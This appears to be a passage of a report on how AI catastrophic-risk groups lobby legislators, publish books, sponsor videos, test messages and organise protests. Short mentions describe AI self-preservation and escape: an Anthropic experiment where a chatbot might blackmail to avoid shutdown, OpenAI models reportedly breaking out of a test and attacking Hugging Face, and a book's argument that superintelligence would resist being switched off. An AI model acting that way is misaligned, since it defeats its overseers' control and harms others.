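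According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Schumer gave each participant thirty seconds to state their p(doom) and "p(hope)". Bourgon gave a figure in double digits and said he didn't find it useful to be more exact, because the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable. Russell rejected the question because people would decide the outcome, unlike the weather. He observed afterwards that the participants who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Money may have influenced their beliefs, but people who already think AI is safe are also more willing to invest in it.

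Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that developers would probably soon build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. He wrote that nobody understands how such systems work well enough to direct their aims, and that building them before solving that problem would most likely cause human extinction. He asked for a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI. Until that office existed, he wanted companies to be required to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government's new AI Safety Institute, which could stop development in a national security emergency. He also proposed a registry of the location, owner and use of advanced chips, and a coalition of countries that would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe.

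Much of this resembled Yudkowsky's plan in TIME, including the refusal to exempt governments or armies, but Bourgon left out the air strikes. He broke a policy that seemed unthinkable into steps Congress could take one at a time, such as funding more inspectors to catch chip smugglers.

The senators also heard the opposite case in the same room. The investor Martin Casado devoted part of his statement to "The Threat of AI Doomerism" and complained that people predicted the end of humanity with little or no data (Casado, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). Janet Haven, who ran a research institute, said the best way to address theoretical future risks was to address the ways AI was already harming Americans (Data & Society, *Written Statement US Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023). Schumer said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophe than he had expected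 (Axios, *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023).

MIRI reasonably took the forum as a sign that its subject had become respectable, but few senators attended. Miller lists only two besides the four hosts. The bipartisan plan that followed in 2024 included a section on risks, but Congress did not create the licensing office or chip registry that Bourgon had proposed.

### Testimony since 2024

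In September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from former employees of AI companies. They included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, who had signed the ethics researchers' reply to the pause letter (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Both sides of that dispute could testify that outsiders depended too much on what companies chose to disclose.

By 2025 the campaigners were testifying themselves. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network spoke about superintelligence and loss of control to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Its members already thought of AI as a security matter, which made them a promising audience in one way, but a committee set up to examine the rivalry with China is also likely to ask how America can win.

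The longest series of hearings took place in Canada. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group's work had led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included Miotti, Bourgon, Tegmark and David Krueger. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute could therefore make their case on the public record after ControlAI had met Canadian legislators in private. Miotti's evidence that the meetings led to the hearings is mainly that the meetings came first.

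### SB 1047

California, unlike Congress and the Canadian Parliament, had a bill close to passing. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

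In California, outside groups known as sponsors help write and promote bills. SB 1047 had three: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California, which usually works on incomes and corporate power. The last two gave the bill supporters from outside the catastrophic-risk field.

The campaign combined expert endorsements with public pressure. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a letter of support. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a second letter, and more than a hundred actors, directors and other entertainers signed a third. Supporters phoned Governor Gavin Newsom's office. Both sides had polls, with contradictory results. One for the Center for AI Safety found 77 per cent in favour, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against.

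OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi and several other Californian Democrats in Congress also opposed it, so party loyalty explained little of the dispute. Opponents argued that the bill would drive companies out of the state, discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to modify, and interfere in a matter for the federal government. In August Wiener removed a proposed state regulator from the bill and restricted the attorney general's power to sue over harm that had not yet occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

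Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He had also said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on the industry. Unlike the legislature, which debated and voted in public, Newsom made his decision in private, so it is impossible to tell how much weight he gave to the callers, the companies or his stated reasons.

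Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on a different approach, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Encode was again a sponsor. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to be able to shut down a model. New York's governor signed a comparable law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

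Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly claim that losing the campaign didn't stop Wiener from passing a weaker law a year later, though people who feared a backlash might have predicted that it would. The campaign may also have made some law on advanced AI hard to avoid, and negotiation with experts and companies may then have determined how mild it would be. But Newsom might have signed a transparency law in 2024 if Wiener had offered him one.

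### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI approaches legislators one at a time, explains the risk of extinction, and asks them to support a public statement. It began in Britain in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reported that she had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026. Members of the Commons, the Lords or the devolved legislatures attended 126 of these in person, and only staff attended the other 14.

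The statement notes that leading scientists and AI executives regard extinction from AI as a global priority. It distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Several MPs and staffers warned García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, but after forty or fifty, she wrote, supporters began introducing colleagues and the campaign spread faster.

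By 5 May 2026 ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. These figures appear in lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the most detailed assessment of the campaign. The assessment isn't independent, because it was written by members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, ControlAI could comment on the draft, and much of the data came from ControlAI. The signatures are easier to check than the meetings with legislators, because ControlAI's website lists its supporters, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

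The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed, although only about three of its staff worked on Parliament. The closest match is Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that also asked parliamentarians for public support but relied on pressure from constituents instead of briefings. Zero Hour gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, or about 45 a year, while ControlAI gained more than 90 a year. ControlAI compares less well on MPs alone. It had fewer than fifty after sixteen months, while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on Europe, had 87 after twelve. But the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and an issue voters already knew.

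About 48.5 per cent of the previously uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI went on to sign. At that rate, its 160 or so meetings would have produced about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so probably came from people who signed without a briefing or before one. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and the assessment attributes five to ten signatures to them. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature, though the emails may also have helped ControlAI get meetings.

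ControlAI now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the statement's signatories agreed only to a call for regulation. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, told Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would include formal recognition of the threat and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Supporters of a halt would probably not have asked for that investment.

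The campaign has also produced proposals for laws. In March 2026 eleven MPs backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). Private members' bills like this one seldom become law without the government's help. Lawmakers' growing interest also had causes other than the briefings. García Martínez herself had named deepfakes and the speed of AI progress, and Sobel's bill followed a summer in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

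ControlAI also had a part in the American bill by Sanders and Casar. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk* that ControlAI had shared a draft with congressional offices in both parties. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) repeated a claim that ControlAI had drafted Sanders's bill in London, but it offered as proof a line from TIME, which reported only that ControlAI "consulted on" the bill. Outside groups of every kind help write bills, so the fair complaint is that voters cannot read the advice behind this one.

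Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill went to committee in September, and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought that some AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to pass the Senate, but that the 67 needed to override a presidential veto would be much harder to find.

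### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tried something similar in Washington and ran out of money. It had been among the first groups to lobby Congress openly about catastrophic AI risk, and in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) it praised senators for discussing existential risk. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI with independent audits. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, gave eight briefings on Capitol Hill, and persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft bills that, in the centre's view, made the bills safer.

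After the centre closed in 2025, a former employee said that nobody really knew what its impact had been. The former employee accepted that it had hired too fast, put people in roles that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members to disagreements over strategy. But funders also demanded more of advocacy than of research. The former employee roughly estimated that advocacy received less than 3 per cent of the money for AI safety. Funders replied, in effect, that clumsy advocacy can turn an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas failed research only wastes effort.

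The centre's director had estimated that American AI governance employed three researchers for every advocate and argued that this was backwards. The former employee thought five to one was closer. García Martínez agreed that advocacy needed more money but would not make the ratio the main point. She was right, because one advocate can use the work of many researchers, so a funder can't tell from the ratio alone where the next dollar would do most good. The meetings provide better evidence, since the director found at least five congressional offices that did not know existing whistleblower laws left out AI developers. More research would not have helped those offices, because the fact was already public and nobody had told them.

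### Had lawmakers simply never heard the argument?

Miotti told The Epoch Times in December 2025 that most lawmakers "still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers" (*More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*). *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. That estimate is a guess from experience, but the essay also reports that 15 of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned a takeover. It adds that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society.

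These figures make it plausible that many officials have never heard the argument, but they don't show that hearing it would change policy. Casado knew the argument well and rejected it, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after months of public debate, and about half of the uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI did not sign.

The CeSIA essay cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, even though they are among the most effective forms of persuasion that researchers have measured. It concludes that policymakers need to hear the case repeatedly and from different people. If single conversations do so little, many of the politicians who signed the statement after one meeting with ControlAI were probably sympathetic already, or found it easy to accept.

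CeSIA differs from ControlAI more in method than in diagnosis. Its co-founder estimates that about 70 per cent of its work is invisible to outsiders, much of it private memos and letters to a single official. The co-founder at first brought urgent talking points to meetings, but later found it more effective to help officials with their current work, even if it had little to do with catastrophe. After some weeks or months, the officials might ask for advice on the subject CeSIA cared about. In France this may involve only two or three people, because the president's and ministers' advisers matter more for AI than members of parliament do, and much of the law comes from Brussels. CeSIA says this approach led to new questions, including one on whistleblower protection, in an international scheme under which AI companies report on their safety practices.

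CeSIA's head admits that an adviser who works quietly may never mention AI's risks, for fear of becoming unwelcome. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which its head now thinks was a mistake. It also declined to sign a joint submission that avoided naming any specific risk, although most of the roughly ten organisations behind it had signed a call for international limits on AI. Trusted advisers can also lose their contacts overnight when the government changes, whereas a legislator's public signature stays on the record.

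Another person who works on AI policy in France doubted that the outcomes CeSIA had listed came from its efforts, and pointed out that nobody can correct bad work they cannot see. CeSIA's co-founder replied that the list was meant to show that such work exists, that CeSIA had not attended most of the meetings concerned, and that outside pressure might have made the insiders' success possible. An official text that adopts CeSIA's wording is reasonable evidence that CeSIA influenced the wording, but the officials may have chosen those words because they already agreed.

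ControlAI can show more, since anyone can count its signatories and read the debates, but it has not shown what Parliament would have done without it. It contacts hundreds of legislators who have never heard of it and can't meet them all at once, so it could easily find out by choosing at random whom to approach first. If those legislators then asked more questions about superintelligence than the ones still waiting, or voted differently from them, the briefings would be the most likely reason.

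## Journalists, books and video

ControlAI's staff briefed more than a hundred British politicians in separate meetings, which would be impossible with a whole electorate. Catastrophic-risk organisations reach the wider public mainly through people who already have an audience, such as journalists, publishers and video-makers. They write opinion articles and books, give reporters interviews and information, fund reporting jobs and sponsor videos.

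### MIRI's press office

MIRI's 2024 communications plan distinguished "rock" content, such as a website or a book, which stays useful for years, from "wave" content, such as an interview or a social media post, which follows the news and soon disappears. MIRI imagined a person who hears about extinction risk on a talk show, looks up a book or MIRI's website, and then subscribes to a newsletter that keeps the subject in mind. Some people drop out at each step, so MIRI mapped the cycle to see where it might be losing them. It decided to build rock content first because it expected that to bring the most benefit over time.

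Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* described a slow first year. The team began 2024 with two people and hired three more, including Howe. Two of the staff ran a press office, arranging interviews, answering journalists' background questions and putting documentary makers in touch with MIRI's spokespeople. Yudkowsky appeared on the American television programme PBS News Hour in August. In 2023 the media had wanted more interviews than MIRI could supply. Demand fell somewhat in 2024, but MIRI still found it hard to recruit new spokespeople.

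MIRI also missed its 2024 launch date for the new website, mostly because of the writing. Its senior staff had spent years arguing with clever people and knew how they often misread MIRI's case. The new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. To settle this, one writer tried services for rapid message testing, and Duleba held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. Howe reported that this had produced some new hypotheses, which still needed testing.

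### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The main publication was a book for general readers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argued that engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and so do not fully understand how the systems produce their answers or what goals they will end up with. They also argued that intelligence does not bring kindness, so a very capable system could pursue aims that nobody chose. Whatever its aims, it would probably benefit from gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching it off, and humans would be in its way. They concluded that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they called for an immediate halt.

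MIRI ran the book's launch like a commercial campaign. In a newsletter headed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it offered people who preordered two online events with the authors and announced a competition to design advertisements. Preorders count towards a book's first week of sales, which largely decides whether it becomes a bestseller. Before publication, a supporter put the book's preorders at about 5,000, citing a question-and-answer session about it.

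*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. According to the online post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, it reached seventh place on the New York Times list for combined print and electronic non-fiction, and eighth for hardcovers. The lists rank books against others on sale that week and don't give sales figures. One reader of the post was puzzled that a bestseller had so few Amazon reviews. MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. Publishers have since released translations, including Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian.

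The book's title put off fewer prominent people than some supporters had feared, as *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* noted before publication. The endorsers included Bengio, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, a retired three-star general, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The list shows that worry about AI crosses party lines, but it is poor evidence of how typical readers responded, because publishers print only praise.

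Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as MIRI acknowledged. The Guardian and the New Statesman named it among their books of the year. A review in the Indian newspaper Business Standard praised the clarity of the opening part on how companies make AI systems. The science writer Adam Becker attacked the book in The Atlantic. According to a summary of his review for Japanese readers in yomoyomo's *触媒としての人工知能* (2026), Becker thought the concept of superintelligence was vague and that the authors equated brains with AI too easily. He also thought that an AI that hoards power and removes everyone in its way was a billionaire's desires projected onto a machine.

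Becker's last point is the most memorable, but it barely weakens the argument. Resources are useful for almost any purpose, whether or not the people who first worried about this lived near billionaires. The charge of vagueness is more serious, because the book's conclusion depends on a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything that matters in a conflict. yomoyomo, who is unsympathetic to both AI enthusiasts and "doomers", still thought the reasoning described a possibility that nobody could dismiss out of hand.

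MIRI wanted governments to reach an international agreement to stop building advanced AI, but it asked much less of ordinary readers. *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) linked to discussion questions for reading groups and offered help organising the groups, perhaps with free copies of the book. In its earlier communications plan, MIRI had asked supporters to talk to friends and family about the danger, share introductory material and vote with AI in mind.

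MIRI wrote that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recalled that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress that January. In March Senator Sanders released a video of a conversation in Berkeley with the book's two authors. He asked Yudkowsky what he meant by saying that AI would discard humans, and Yudkowsky told him to assume that everybody would die. Sanders was already anxious about AI and robots, so they may have given him a stronger argument without changing his mind.

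There is less evidence that the book won MIRI many new donors. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, which ended three and a half months after publication, aimed to raise $6 million, including a matching grant of $1.6 million. Supporters gave enough to secure the grant, but MIRI put the amount raised at just over $1.8 million. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact. It planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, produce less new material of its own and help others explain the danger to their audiences.

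Other writers have since made similar demands in different ways. The journalist Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) is about the attempt to build machines that can replace all human labour. He wrote it partly for sceptics and people on the left, and publications including The Guardian and The Nation ran adaptations. Lovely is more specific than MIRI about what readers who are convinced should do next. He directs them to Irreplaceable, a campaign group that is organising a national walkout, and he is donating his royalties to the group.

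### Paying for reporters

Some donors fund journalists as well as trying to persuade them. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a fellowship that trains reporters and funds them to work in major newsrooms. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which discloses that the Future of Life Institute is a Tarbell donor. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* lists the Tarbell Fellowship among earlier attempts by "the AI safety-minded" to inform ordinary people.

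An editor who believed the fellowship simply supported good reporting would worry that a donor campaigning for a ban on superintelligence helps fund an organisation that pays reporters to cover AI. Even without seeing any articles, the donor exerts a mild form of agenda control, because money for AI reporters means more stories about AI, perhaps at the expense of other subjects. How serious the problem is depends largely on whether the newspaper's own editors choose and edit the stories, whether donors are kept away from them, and whether readers learn who paid.

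Newsrooms also have good reason to accept the help, because a reporter with specialist training is harder for both AI companies and catastrophic-risk organisations to mislead.

### Sponsored video and film

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and early 2026, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One video that ControlAI paid an established creator to make had 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, the science programme founded by Hank Green, had 1.8 million.

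It did not buy the agreement of Green, who told the Post that he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". View counts also do not measure how many people watched to the end or changed their minds.

The Future of Life Institute supports creators on a larger scale. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects through a digital media programme begun in 2025, and according to its application form it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in the Bay Area, took about a dozen experienced creators and required them to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, a subject that could include job losses as well as extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, who mostly talks about AI and work, said that about 70 per cent of her audience were women and that many viewers belonged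 to the African diaspora, so they might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

Creators change the message as they pass it on. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species covers AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment that found a chatbot might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but people who saw only the title learned the most alarming part of a controlled experiment without learning its conditions.

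In July 2026 MIRI helped fund a month-long residence in Berkeley called Plz Don't Kill Us. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, reported that nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free on condition that each posted a short video every day. The videos did not have to mention AI. The organisers hoped that creators who made friends in the field would later talk about it sincerely to their followers. They also wanted contacts with future celebrities whom they could "call on" when needed.

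Most of the creators never had a viral video. One of the biggest hits, with more than 6 million views, corrected false claims about how much water data centres use and was not about extinction. An organiser said he would encourage videos arguing against the risk, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of videos and never saw one that did. Free accommodation, visiting experts and admired hosts may have discouraged disagreement without any rule against it.

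Critics call such projects astroturfing, which means disguising paid support as a spontaneous movement. One participant agreed that the residence fitted "the technical definition". The investor Marc Andreessen complained of "unaccountable dark money", although his own firm had recently run an eight-week course for content creators. Creators can answer the charge most simply by naming their sponsor in the video, so that viewers can give the video less weight if they like.

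Documentary makers keep more independence. *The AI Doc* follows the film-maker Daniel Roher as he looks into AI's dangers while expecting a child. *MIRI Newsletter 125* describes it as an official selection at the Sundance and SXSW festivals, and says that two MIRI staff members gave interviews but MIRI took no part in production. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026.

### Which messages move people

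In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested the field's preferred message against alternatives. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now campaign on AI safety, and they accept that AI might cause human extinction. The team wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

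In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and respondents chose the strongest and the weakest. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high rating. The survey aimed to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents saw each message three or four times on average, or about 3,500 showings per message in total.

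Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least with the wording. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth of six themes.

The method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest message may still persuade some people. Three sentences are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. One unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Still, the result for existential risk was similar across so many groups that better wording alone would probably not have put it first.

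Respondents in this test were guessing what would make them act. Social Change Lab, a British research group, set out to measure this more directly. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk* it had requested $52,750 for experiments in Britain and the United States. Its British trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation. (The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers would act.)

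The two studies have similar findings on extinction but differ on jobs. In Social Change Lab's trial, people tended to mention job losses first but weren't especially willing to act on them. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their focus groups, where people cared about their work but often saw retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter. Polls about people's biggest worries are therefore a poor guide to which issues will get them to attend a meeting.

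Other experiments measured concern instead of action. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reported on one by Hoes and Gilardi with more than 10,000 participants. Reading about a future catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not make them less worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Ethics researchers who answered the pause letter had claimed that talk of extinction distracts from those harms, and this result weakens their claim, at least for public opinion. The experiment did not test legislators and journalists, who have less time to spare.

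Stories also work better when they focus on an identifiable victim. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several accounts of harm from AI. All of the accounts raised concern, but those about identifiable individuals raised it significantly more than those built on statistics, because readers found them more vivid. This technique is hard to apply to extinction, which would kill all eight billion people and has not happened.

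Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that the message fails for three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They admitted that they had borrowed these explanations from research on other subjects and had no direct evidence that they apply to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, was a counterexample because it did affect public opinion. They attributed this to the many viewers who remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

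Some people do not believe the danger is that great. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collects reasons people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Many objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. A psychological barrier cannot fully explain why people who considered the claim disagreed with it.

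### The dispute over extinction talk

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should begin with jobs, children and relationships, and then turn public pressure into rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anger about chatbots that encourage suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. They conceded that this anger could just as easily lead only to age limits on chatbots.

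MIRI had rejected this kind of approach in 2024, when it decided to be blunt because it thought only "the full unvarnished message" would lead to measures as drastic as it wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* observed that MIRI and its more moderate colleagues each sincerely believed their own position and also thought it was better public relations. Lovely had first tried the moderate approach. He wrote in his newsletter, also called Obsolete, that he had looked for proposals that would not get him dismissed as naive, but had come to think that doing so was not serious. After the book appeared, one supporter complained online that the AI safety community had smothered a powerful slogan with qualifications.

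Honesty was one reason for those qualifications. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book expresses much more certainty than many people who worry about extinction have. The Washington Post reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Opponents also blame such language for violence. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". One attack cannot show how the book affected its many readers, but it gives writers a reason to state clearly that they oppose violence.

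Softening the message can mislead people in another way. An organisation might recruit parents with stories about chatbots and then count them as supporters of a ban on superintelligence, which they may never have considered. Campaigning for child safety is honest if the organisation wants child safety laws and says what else it wants.

How much this matters depends on the policy. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents supported six measures, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. An organisation that wants only these measures has little need to persuade anyone that humanity might die out. A worldwide halt is harder to justify without the argument about extinction. A guaranteed income might satisfy someone who fears for their job, and a chatbot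 that children cannot use might satisfy a parent, even if companies went on to build superintelligence.

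## Protests and membership groups

Protest groups ask more of people than videos about AI do. They ask supporters to stand outside an office or hand out leaflets, and a few groups ask them to risk arrest. MIRI decided in 2024 to leave this work to others. Elmore, who argued in 2023 that the field was neglecting public pressure, leads PauseAI US, one of the protest groups.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and Pull the Plug

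Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants to halt work on the most advanced AI models. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the pause letter inspired its name, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By the autumn of 2026 it was a confederation of groups in 17 countries. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with the same aim.

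PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. In May 2024 its leaders told Wired that they were not considering sit-ins or encampments near AI offices (quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*). Elmore said she wanted to be "the moderate base" for other organisations. Meindertsma agreed that more disruptive action was not justified at the moment.

Anyone can join PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, but becoming an active volunteer takes longer. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, said it welcomed people with any worry about AI, provided they agreed with its proposed solutions (Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). New members can therefore help decide how to campaign for a pause, but not whether to demand one. This isn't improper, since nobody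 has to join, but it means that PauseAI does poorly on the test of refusal and that its growth is not evidence that people chose a pause after weighing the alternatives.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore says she "kicked them out". In 2024 they founded Stop AI in San Francisco. The group demands a permanent international ban on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks). Its members have blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained doors shut (Morgan, 2026).

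Stop AI also uses trials to campaign. In November 2025 an investigator for its defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a public event. Stop AI announced that a jury of "normal people" would be asked about the extinction threat for the first time. Courts choose jurors partly by lot, as the organisers of citizens' panels do, but this jury had to decide whether the defendants had committed a crime, not what to do about AI.

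Stop AI is also the clearest case of a group changing its message. In autumn 2025 it elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because he thought very frightened people "just kind of shut down". Kirchner apparently considered this a betrayal of the group's radical message and stormed out of a planning meeting. By April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders.

Pull the Plug started in Britain around the turn of 2026. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded it (Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). That autumn it had about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. These figures come from a Guardian report republished by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. A Croatian summary, Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati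 na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, also credits the Guardian.

Unlike PauseAI, Pull the Plug favours direct action. In September 2026 one of its members stood on a chair at a London AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Weeks later, two activists unfurled a banner at an industry dinner where an executive from the chip company Nvidia was due to speak. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, filmed them.

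Pull the Plug's main demand differs from those of the other two groups. On its *About Us* page, it says it is not "anti-AI" and asks the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted, and assemblies with that authority would have delegated power on Arnstein's ladder. If the government refuses, Pull the Plug intends to organise an assembly itself. But it also calls on the government to "listen to the people and regulate AI", so it already expects the public to favour regulation.

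Recruits to Pull the Plug can meet in local groups. The form for its December 2026 march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lets people choose a bloc, such as climate, trade union or student, and the work they want to do, from "action planning" to art and fundraising. Volunteers who plan actions have some influence over tactics, but the demand for binding assemblies came from the founders.

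### From two people to a few hundred

PauseAI UK held its first protest in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Alistair Stewart organised it, and the only other person there was Joseph Miller, who now directs the group (Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people. Elmore thought the numbers were low because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

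The march of February 2026 was the largest AI protest Britain had seen. PauseAI and Pull the Plug led the crowd from OpenAI's London office to those of Meta and Google, demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Transformer reported an estimated 300 people at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards in which small groups talked about their fears. (The Future of Life Institute funds both PauseAI and Transformer's publisher.) The peak turnout was tiny compared with London's marches for other causes, but roughly ten times the turnout of the previous summer.

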